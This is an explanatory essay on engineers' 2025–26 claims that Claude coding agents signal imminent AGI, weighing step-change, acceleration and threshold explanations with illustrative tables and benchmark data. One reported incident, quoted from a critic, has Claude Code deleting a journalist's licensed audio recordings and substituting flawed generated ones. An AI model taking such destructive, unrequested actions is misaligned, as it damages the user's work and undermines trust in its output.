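# Software engineers' forecasts of AGI within a few years, and the evidence on sudden jumps in AI capability

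## What are the forecasts about, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and estimates of its arrival range from "already here" to late this century or never. Since late 2025, many software engineers have reported that new AI models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, changed their daily work within a few months. They conclude that AGI must be at most a few years away.

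An engineer who draws the conclusion from the report has to claim that the models improved suddenly, that progress has therefore sped up, and that faster progress in programming will soon lead to AGI. People in the debate often make these claims together, and they use "AGI" to mean quite different things.

### Coding agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can propose code, but a programmer must then paste the code into a file, run it and fix any errors. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's harness is Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it runs in the programmer's terminal (the window for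 typed commands) and gives the model access to the project's files and any command the programmer could type there.

The model acts on files only through the harness. It outputs a request, such as "run the tests" (small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model's next request depends on that result. In Anthropic's example, the instruction is "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the cycle repeats with the new error message. A single instruction can lead to dozens of such actions. The programmer can also ask for a plan first, in which case the agent proposes changes without making any.

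The exchange is shorter for everyday work. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a programmer asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result for the programmer to check.

How useful an agent is also depends on its harness. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long session Claude Code has to summarize the earlier conversation, and the summary may drop instructions that the programmer gave at the start. Handling that problem better would make the agent more useful even if the model stayed the same. A better model can also need less help from its harness. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that earlier Claude models had needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots. So an engineer who says that "the new model"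 changed everything is describing a model and a harness together, and usually can't tell how much each contributed. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits the combination of Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

Engineers say that since November 2025 they have been able to hand harder work to coding agents. Coding agents already existed before then. Claude Code came out in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) traces the first impressive coding and tool use to earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7.

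### How far the bar for AGI moves

People can agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether AGI exists. In February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 appeared on the same day, some users of the models argued that it did. Their test requires a system to reason about new problems, plan things nobody has done before, pursue goals (including sub-goals it has set itself), and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. They granted that the models could not do physical work, but blamed that mostly on missing harnesses and robotics. They also accepted that the models lacked much of what people used to expect of AGI, such as continuous learning from experience.

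Because the definition only requires a system to "attempt" tasks, one that tries nearly everything and fails at a good part of it would qualify. That is a defensible use of "general", but meeting the definition is little evidence that the system could replace anyone.

Older definitions already differed in this way. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has collected several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and does not exclude physical jobs. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale from "Emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman". ChatGPT counted as Emerging AGI on that scale, so people could have announced the arrival of AGI of some sort years before Opus 4.6.

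The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records, and the public, sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, and running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that outdid nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but fell short in one other desk job would not qualify.

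A footnote in the same publication sets a different bar for AGI, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which a system at the 92nd percentile would not meet. The survey question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers include a guess about how long experts will disagree over it.

The third bar, the automated coder, concerns only programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that a company building AGI has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The company could still employ every one of its engineers, and they could still be doing valuable work, as long as losing them would hurt it less than losing the AI. For AGI proper, the same forecasters use a separate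 milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecast dates vary with these definitions. According to the February argument, AGI already exists. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is mid-2028, and Lifland's is mid-2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicts 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Different people made these forecasts, so the definitions can't account for the whole gap. But an engineer who predicts "AGI by 2028" and means the automated coder is not contradicting an expert who predicts 2050 and means AI that can do every desk job.

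*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper, proposes a measurable definition, arguing that the lack of a concrete one obscures the gap between specialised AI and human-level cognition. Forecasters have not agreed on this or any other definition, so a predicted date means almost nothing unless the forecaster also states which definition they used.

### Step change, acceleration, threshold effect

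"It suddenly got much better" can describe three different events. A step change is a one-off rise in capability to well above the earlier trend. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A threshold effect is a large change in usefulness that occurs when a small, on-trend gain in capability crosses some practical limit.

Suppose a capability score has been rising by 2 points a quarter, and something happens in the fourth quarter. For the threshold effect, suppose an engineer has 20 tasks a week, and 16 of them become worth handing to an agent once the score passes 105. Below that score, checking and repairing the agent's work takes longer than doing the task by hand.

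| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend: score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Step change: score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| Acceleration: score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Threshold effect: score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Threshold effect: tasks handed over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

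With the threshold effect, the engineer's week changes completely in the fourth quarter, but there is no unusual change in the score. The step change and the acceleration both put the score above the old trend in that quarter, so a single reading cannot distinguish them. Both also give a score of 116 in the sixth quarter before diverging again. Only the later readings show whether the score's rate of increase has changed.

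A forecast of AGI by a given date is a fourth claim, and it requires more than the other three: a rate of progress, a reason to think that rate will hold, and a score that counts as AGI. If that score is 140, a number chosen only for illustration, the old trend reaches it in quarter 21. The step change adds 6 extra points, equal to three quarters of ordinary progress, so it brings the date forward nine months to quarter 18. The acceleration brings it forward to quarter 12, and the threshold effect leaves it at quarter 21. An engineer could have the same overwhelming experience in all three cases, but the right revision to the forecast would range from nothing to more than two years.

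A threshold effect could still cause an acceleration later if engineers at AI companies use newly useful agents to build better models sooner. That is a further claim about AI research and needs its own evidence.

Some of the people closest to the debate distinguish these claims. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in *November Inflection*, describes a threshold effect in which models got "incrementally better" until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could solve much harder coding problems. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that measured progress on coding tasks continued along the fast trend that began in 2024, but that there may have been "an even bigger shift" in the real world, where coding agents "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Anthropic did use the phrase "step-change" about its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, but as quoted in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads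 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026), the phrase referred to finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, not to capability in general.

In most of the arguments, two real measures replace the invented score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

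### The Claude releases

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, followed by Sonnet and then Opus. In 2026 the company added two lines above them, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that a Fable and a Mythos with the same number are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and blocks or limits help with some cybersecurity and biology requests. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

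| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | General release |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | General release |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Restricted: selected organisations only |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | General release |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 general, with an interruption; Mythos 5 restricted |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | General release |
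| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 general; Mythos 5.1 restricted |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | General release |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 general; Mythos 5.2 restricted |

Anthropic first gave nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, access to Mythos Preview and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Access to Fable 5 was interrupted soon after its launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an apology for the lost access, then a notice that it had been restored. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the withdrawal to government directives.

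Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview but was the weaker model, as Anthropic conceded at the time in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). For two months, most working engineers could not use the strongest Claude model that had been announced. The reports of transformed work from the winter of 2025–26 concern Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so they are not evidence about Mythos Preview, and its high scores can't explain them.

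How large a jump looks also depends on which model a person used before. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of agentic coding, Anthropic reports scores of 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2, a gain of almost 17 points in ten weeks. But Opus 5.5, released between the two, scores 45.5%, so Fable 5.2 raised the best score among generally available Claude models by less than 4 points when it came out in November. A cheaper model line can also catch up with a more expensive one, which feels like a leap to people who use the cheaper line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls that model "a major step up from Opus 5" and puts it level on most work with Fable 5.1, which was already three weeks old.

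On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next frontier model, moving the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time for better security and alignment work, and that the models already on sale will stay available.

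## What have software engineers reported, and how do they argue from it to AGI?

The best-known reports appeared between late December 2025 and February 2026. Some engineers reported how much code Claude had written for them, some described a single project, and some said only that they had stopped typing code. Several worked for Anthropic or ran companies that sell AI products.

### The reports

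On 26 December 2025, Jackson Kernion, who had worked at Anthropic for more than four years, wrote that he had joined the company to help build AGI and that Opus 4.5 was "as much AGI as I ever hoped for". SmarterX's (2026) timeline of the holiday posts also includes his defence from the next day. He said that anyone who used Claude Code would see it write arbitrary software, run into errors, reliably fix them and follow instructions perfectly. All of that evidence concerns programming. Kernion also didn't say how much AGI he had hoped for, so we can't check his claim against anyone else's definition.

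Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said he had gone a month without opening a code editor while Opus 4.5 wrote around 200 pull requests, according to *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post from the same week. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a project. Cherny then gave a fuller count of 259 pull requests in thirty days, with about 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, all written by Claude Code with Opus 4.5.

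That averages about 150 added lines per pull request, though the same forum post says many of the pull requests may have been fixes of a few lines. The project grew by only about 2,000 lines, so most of the work replaced existing code, which can be very useful. But the count shows only who typed the code, not how closely Cherny steered the agent or how long he would have taken alone. Promoting Claude Code is also part of his job.

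Cherny's story about a memory leak (a fault in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs) is more informative, because Claude diagnosed the fault as well as writing the fix. Cherny started looking for the cause by hand, with the usual diagnostic tools. A colleague working on the same fault asked Claude to take a snapshot of the program's memory and look for objects that shouldn't still be there. Claude found the cause on its first attempt and submitted a fix.

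The report that spread most widely came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google whose team had spent a year on systems that coordinate several AI agents. In early January 2026 she wrote that she had given Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts, in which she also says that the result was imperfect and that she was building "a toy version" on top of existing ideas, without Google's confidential details.

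Dogan added on 4 January that Google had built several versions during the year, none of them a clear winner, according to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026). She said that an agent given the best surviving ideas can produce a decent toy version in about an hour, but not something fit for production. Much of the year therefore went on finding out which ideas were good, work that Claude did not have to repeat. Still, Dogan was praising a competitor's product, and she said Claude had made good design suggestions that she hadn't asked for in any depth.

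Reports also came from outside the AI companies. *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025 and realised only afterwards that it was his last. In February, Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, describes how an engineer there can ask Claude for a bug fix by phone on the way to the office and merge the finished work before arriving. Söderström credited the system with more than 50 new features in 2025. Most of that year came before Opus 4.5, so the figure can't show a jump in November.

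A few reports came from people who had been unimpressed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview published in October 2025 that the industry was overselling its agents and that their output was "slop". Ten weeks later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A change of mind like this is better evidence than praise from someone who was already enthusiastic. But the factor of ten was Karpathy's guess at what he might achieve, not a gain he had observed.

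The computer scientist Donald Knuth had a similar surprise in March (Willison, 2026). Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and he said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. His is one of the few prominent reports about mathematics rather than programming.

Simon Willison gives the most precise account of what changed. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he recalls that before Opus 4.5 he had to correct Claude Code so often that it wasn't clearly saving him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right for his everyday problems. He again describes a threshold effect in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), saying that agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use.

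Even careful witnesses are unclear about which model caused the jump. In January, Willison (2026) credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 "in November", and *November Inflection* names the same two models, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1 instead. The date is even less certain because busy engineers had time to experiment over the Christmas holidays.

### Shumer's argument

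These reports stop short of a forecast for other professions. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing tools, supplied one in February 2026 in an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* puts its audience at more than 80 million reported views. The argument, as it appears in Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, and in summaries of the longer original, runs roughly as follows:

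1. AI now does the technical work of Shumer's own job. He describes an app, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, better than he would have made it.
2. The latest models are a break with the past. New techniques made progress much faster in 2025, and the newest models "aren't incremental improvements".
3. AI companies concentrated on programming first because programming is how they build better AI, and their models now help to build the next ones.
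4. Other work will follow, because AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work". Shumer lists law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service.
5. It will happen soon. The people building AI say one to five years, and the underlying capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026.

He concludes that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term. The version in *Fortune* doesn't use the term AGI, but it describes a general substitute for cognitive work, which is close to what AGI usually means. Together, the five steps of his argument imply something like AGI by about 2031.

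**AI does the technical work.** In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science and a prominent critic of language models, objects that Shumer offers no data. He points out that the METR time horizons Shumer cites require only a 50% success rate. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Marcus also recalls that others could not replicate Shumer's earlier claims about his own model.

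Sean Welsh, a consultant who programs with the same tools, writes in Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* that they are great and that he now spends less time coding. But he has not managed to walk away for four hours and return to a perfect application, and he says the AI still makes mistakes and does things he doesn't want.

Marcus concedes that something has changed and that users can leave recent systems to run for longer. He quotes a skilled programmer who "sometimes" shares Shumer's experience, and who thinks the improvement makes the systems more dangerous because people stop checking output that usually looks right. These accounts support a weaker premise than Shumer's, that an agent often produces a good program but somebody has to check it. Shumer is inconsistent on this point too, saying first that the work needs "no corrections" and then that it's "usually perfect". This matters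 for the forecast because, if somebody competent still has to check, the AI has taken over a large part of the job but the remaining part requires the same expertise.

**The models are a break with the past.** In the original essay, Shumer writes that GPT-5.3-Codex had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste." Manton (2026), a developer who singles out this passage in *AI and taste*, finds good points and some drama in the essay. Developers who spoke to Nolan described a slower transformation, over about a year, and some thought the February releases mainly alerted people outside programming to it. Karpathy, by contrast, writes in his February post that the change came in December and was not gradual.

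In his best-known image, Shumer compares his experience to noticing that water has been rising around you and has reached your chest. The image describes steady progress that someone recognizes late, so it gives little support to his premise of "a different thing entirely".

**AI now helps to build AI.** OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself", and Nolan reports Cherny's estimate that Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. A commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* points out that improving Claude Code does not improve the language model inside it. To improve the model, agents would have to speed up the research and training behind it, which takes more than writing the product's code.

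The most developed reply to the claim that other work will follow programming in being automated is by Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor. In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Kahn (2026) argues that programming is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the result. Bad code may fail to compile, meaning the computer can't turn it into a working program, or it may fail its tests. An agent can therefore find and repair its own errors, and an AI company can train a model on millions of attempts without paying a person to judge each one. Kahn writes that there are "no compilers for law" and no unit tests for a medical treatment plan.

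He admits that there is evidence against him, since Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 matched human experts across a diverse range of work on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. But he argues that nobody can be sure what these scores mean, because human experts agreed with each other about the quality of an output only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He concludes that an automated check in many professions might be wrong a third of the time.

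That last step is hasty, because two experts agree with each other only 71% of the time. A grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time is doing nearly as well as a second expert would, and many of its "errors" are cases where experts themselves disagree. The low agreement does support Kahn's narrower point about training, because a company can't automatically reward good work when experts can't agree on which work is good.

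Welsh raises a different objection, that a job carries responsibilities as well as tasks. Somebody has to decide whether an app should exist and whether the legal risk is acceptable, and somebody may have to defend that decision in court. He also denies that coding was ever the hard part of software. In 2010, the Australian state health service Queensland Health introduced a payroll system for about 80,000 staff. It was budgeted at AU$6 million and eventually cost more than AU$1.2 billion. The computers could add up wages, but the project team had not properly understood the rules on overtime, shift rates and local exceptions before writing them into code.

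The responsibility argument is mostly about employment. A system could match a lawyer's work and still be unable to hold a licence, in which case AGI would exist and lawyers would keep their jobs. The payroll example bears more directly on capability, since finding out what thousands of hospital workers are owed is intellectual work that an AGI would have to be able to do.

**It will happen soon.** Kahn expects delays inside large organisations, where data sits in systems that don't connect and regulated firms need to be able to audit every result. Shumer also says that licensing, liability and institutional inertia will slow adoption, and that the effects will take time to spread after the capability arrives. Despite the delays he expects, Kahn believes that AI will massively transform knowledge work by 2029. They are closer on dates than the tone of either piece suggests, and they disagree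 mainly about full automation.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accept the claims about capability but criticize the alarm. They see AI as a tool that lets anybody build software and think Shumer should have encouraged people to use it. Shumer later said he hadn't intended to scare anyone and told CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using AI and experimenting with it. His response answers the complaint about tone, but it doesn't provide the data Marcus asked for or explain how companies will train models on work that a computer can't check.

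### Three projects that outsiders can inspect

Shumer's account of his app is a private anecdote, but other programmers could examine the code from three larger projects. In each of these, the agents had an unusually exact description of what to build.

In February 2026, Anthropic presented a compiler for the programming language C, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. By the company's account, 16 copies of Opus 4.6 worked on it in parallel over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, which cost about $20,000. They wrote roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the resulting compiler could build Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. A human researcher wrote none of the compiler but spent considerable effort on the tests and the agents' working environment.

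The tests had to be changed for Linux, which is so large that when the build failed, all 16 agents worked on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. The researcher had most of the files compiled with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system broke, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could work on a different bug in a different set of files. This method requires a finished, trusted compiler to compare against, and hardly any new product has an equivalent.

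The compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser in January 2026. The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines. Public web standards specify in great detail how a browser should display a page, so again the agents did not have to decide what to make. Outside programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that it would not compile, and Cursor later repaired it. The episode is a good reason to distrust line counts, because they include code that doesn't compile.

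Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, was ported from the programming language Zig to Rust in July 2026. The port amounted to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read code carefully at that rate, so confidence in the new version has to rest on tests. A port is well suited to testing because the old program already works, and an agent can run it wherever the description of what the program should do is unclear.

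These projects are strong evidence that agents can complete very large programming tasks when someone has already defined what counts as correct. A team writing a C compiler or porting a large program by hand would not expect to finish in days. The projects are much weaker evidence about how agents would handle software whose purpose is still unclear, which is the kind that went wrong in Queensland.

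### Engineers who saw little change

Around the turn of the year, one programmer described an experience of Opus 4.5 that was "completely alien" to the enthusiastic posts then spreading. The programmer wanted a note-taking app built from scratch to their own taste. They tried a detailed specification, a planned architecture and step-by-step instructions with tests written first. They also tried giving the agent a short list of features and leaving the rest to it. Neither approach worked without a lot of guidance, and the agent's own tests missed too many bugs. The programmer concluded that there had been "basically no change since August".

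An engineer who worked on a million lines of existing code replied that Opus 4.5 was a clear step up, and that using agents for 80–90% of code changes had become worthwhile for the first time. One example was converting about 2,000 lines of tests from an old framework to a new one, a job the engineer had kept as a private benchmark. After a few early corrections, Opus 4.5 did it in a third of the time the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, had taken, and with fewer bugs. In another example, the agent added a setting to a database connection and correctly updated dozens of places in the code that used it.

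The two then found that they mostly agreed. The second engineer still designed the architecture and wouldn't leave the agent on "a loose leash". The first accepted that models might be good at turning existing code into another form. Neither had seen an agent that could reliably turn a plain-English description into a robust program.

A comment on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* describes such a failure. An engineer was adding a feature to let users who lost their connection to a server reconnect and carry on. If the server was still busy with a task when a user reconnected, it had to wait until the task finished before sending the current state. Claude Code kept proposing to send it immediately, which would have lost the task's result. The engineer worked out the right design, and Claude wrote it correctly into the plan but left out the crucial line when it carried out the plan. After a test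 caught the omission, Claude tried to fix it by sending an update after every task, which is not what the plan said. It needed a nudge to reread the plan before it fixed the code correctly.

Other dissenters doubt that the new abilities extend to the difficult part of the job. In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an engineer who said that typing code had never been the hard part. This engineer thought it was harder to understand systems, find baffling faults and choose designs that would hold up under load, and that language models could do none of these things. "None" is too strong, given Cherny's memory leak. But Willison also quotes an analysis of engineers' own accounts of their work, which likewise gives deciding and specifying what to build as the first of the real bottlenecks.

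### What separates the two groups

Kahn observes that the loudest enthusiasts tend to work alone or at young AI companies, free of old systems and compliance rules. That would suggest that agents do well on new code and badly on old code. But in the exchange about Opus 4.5, the agent succeeded in a million-line codebase and failed on a new app. Old code can be an advantage because it contains many examples of how things should be done and often comes with tests. The new app was for personal note-taking, and only its owner knew how it should work.

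An agent's success seems to depend more on how much of the answer exists before it starts. The compiler project had a language standard and GCC to work from, the Bun port had Bun itself, and Dogan had a year's worth of surviving ideas. Checking matters for the same reason. Cherny's main advice to users is to give Claude a way to verify its own work, which he says doubles or triples the quality of the result. The reconnection bug shows the limit of that advice, because a test can reveal that something is wrong without showing the agent what the engineer wanted.

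The kind of software matters as well, since a model can be good enough for one engineer's work but not for another's, and models became useful for more kinds of software during 2026. In May, a commenter on *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* wondered whether the "inflection point" was just marketing, since the latest OpenAI models still struggled to make a game. A security researcher in the same discussion saw a big inflection in his own field that spring. Willison (2026) later wrote in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* that making games by describing them to an agent had only now become feasible, and singled out Opus 5.5. The commenter may have been right about games in May while Willison was right about everyday programming since November.

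Another possible explanation is the user's skill. Karpathy blamed himself for not getting more out of the tools, and the programmer with the note-taking app wondered whether they were also at fault. Skill surely makes some difference, but it is too convenient as a general explanation, because any failure of the model can be blamed on the user. The programmer with the note-taking app had already tried the methods that enthusiasts recommended.

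How much engineers get from agents also depends on their employer. In *Joy & Curiosity #105* (November 2026), Ball, an engineer at the coding-agent company Amp, wrote that people in software now live on different timelines. At Amp, agents can release and monitor software with very few restrictions. Elsewhere he meets engineers whose every small fix waits for a colleague's approval, or whose employer allows them $50 a week for a cheaper model. Some finish two weeks' work in a day and then wait for a product manager to tell them what to do next. Ball expects everyone to catch up. Looser rules and bigger budgets could fix the first two problems, but the engineers waiting for instructions already have agents that write code faster than they can use it, and they lack decisions about what to build.

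## Why might many engineers report a jump at once, and how much should that count?

Most of the enthusiastic reports date the change to the same few weeks at the end of 2025. A sudden jump in the models' capability would explain that, but so would other factors. Steady improvement may have crossed a practical threshold, or the harness around the models may have improved. The Christmas holiday also gave busy people time to experiment, and readers mostly saw the most striking stories, many of them from people whose employers sell AI. Most of these factors probably contributed.

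### How a small gain can change a working week

Suppose a programming task requires 50 steps, such as reading a file, editing a function or interpreting an error message, and one wrong step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, completes the task with probability p^50. At p = 0.97, that is 22%.

Suppose the task takes an engineer 4 hours by hand. Describing it to the agent and checking the result takes 1.5 hours, and if the agent fails, the engineer still has to do the whole job by hand. If the agent's success rate is s, delegating takes 1.5 + 4 × (1 − s) hours on average, which is less than 4 hours only if s is above 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

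| Chance that a step is right | Chance that the task succeeds | Average hours if delegated | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 22% | 4.63 | By hand |
| 0.98 | 36% | 4.04 | By hand |
| 0.99 | 61% | 3.08 | Delegate |
| 0.995 | 78% | 2.39 | Delegate |

An engineer should do these tasks by hand if the agent works at 0.97, and hand all of them over if it works at 0.99. The break-even point is about 0.981, so a move from 0.980 to 0.982 reverses the decision, though it saves only about seven minutes a task.

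The engineer's habits change much more than their speed. At 0.99, the engineer saves 55 minutes on a 4-hour task and works about 30% faster, but could truthfully say that they now give every task to the agent first.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why engineers disagreed. If specifying and checking a task always take the same share of the time needed to do it by hand, the longest task worth delegating has 32 steps at a per-step success rate of 0.97 and 97 steps at 0.99. People whose tasks mostly fall between those lengths would find most of their work worth delegating after the improvement. Those with shorter tasks were delegating already, and those with 200-step tasks would notice little. Many people could cross the limit together because companies improve their models in separate releases, so everyone who uses a model gets the same improvement on the same day, even when the trend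 across releases is steady.

It's fair to say that going from 0.97 to 0.99 isn't a small gain, since it removes two thirds of the errors. Whether it would be an unusual gain depends on how fast the error rate fell in earlier releases, and an engineer can't tell that from how much their work changed in a week.

The model's weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An agent that gets 3% of its steps wrong but finds and fixes two thirds of those errors does as well as one that gets 99% right the first time. So better tests, or a harness that makes the agent run them, could move an engineer past the limit even if the language model stays the same.

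An agent may also misunderstand the request at the start, carry out every later step competently, and still deliver the wrong program. If it misunderstands 40% of requests and does everything else perfectly, it succeeds 60% of the time whether the task has 10 steps or 500. In that case the table is wrong about long tasks. The 37.5% limit still holds, because it depends on the hours and not on the number of steps. But it assumes that the engineer notices every failure, and a fault that nobody notices until customers complain can take far more than 4 hours to deal with.

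If the threshold explanation is right, a new model should feel no different on work that the old one could already do. Willison (2025) describes such a case in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The new model did most of the work on a release of one of his tools, with changes to 39 files in two days. When his preview access expired, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

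Willison wrote that on 24 November, the day Opus 4.5 came out. On 4 January, he called the same model part of an "inflection point". He had a good explanation for the first result, which was that his tasks might not have been able to reveal a difference between the two models. But his November note doesn't fit well with his later recollection that Claude Code hadn't clearly saved him time before Opus 4.5. The note deserves more weight than the recollection because he wrote it at the time.

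### How a benchmark score can leap

A test score can exaggerate a steady gain in the same way. If a test is far too hard for a model, the score hardly changes when the model gets somewhat better. The same improvement adds many points in the middle range but few near the top, where few are left to gain. The score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.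 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness in early September.

In percentage points, progress seems to have more than tripled in speed, from about 7 points a month between March and July to about 24 points a month after that. The odds, meaning the score divided by what is missing from 100%, tell a different story. Treating the score as a success rate, the odds rose about 3-fold a month in the first period and about 2.7-fold a month in the second. On this scale there was no speeding up. A model whose odds tripled every month from a start of 0.5% would produce these scores:

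| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% | 92% |

Somebody who looked in month 2 and again in month 5 would think that something extraordinary had happened in between.

Three readings from two companies are too few to prove that ability rose steadily, and odds are only one of the scales an analyst could choose. ARC Prize itself calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", but the raw scores alone can't establish that, because a steady trend would also have produced a leap in the scores.

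ARC Prize also gives a reason to expect sharp rises on this test. It found a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had assumed that models would need many more actions than people even in games they eventually solved. Because of this pattern, a model's score on a game can jump from almost zero to nearly full marks, and a modest gain in understanding may cause that jump in many games at once.

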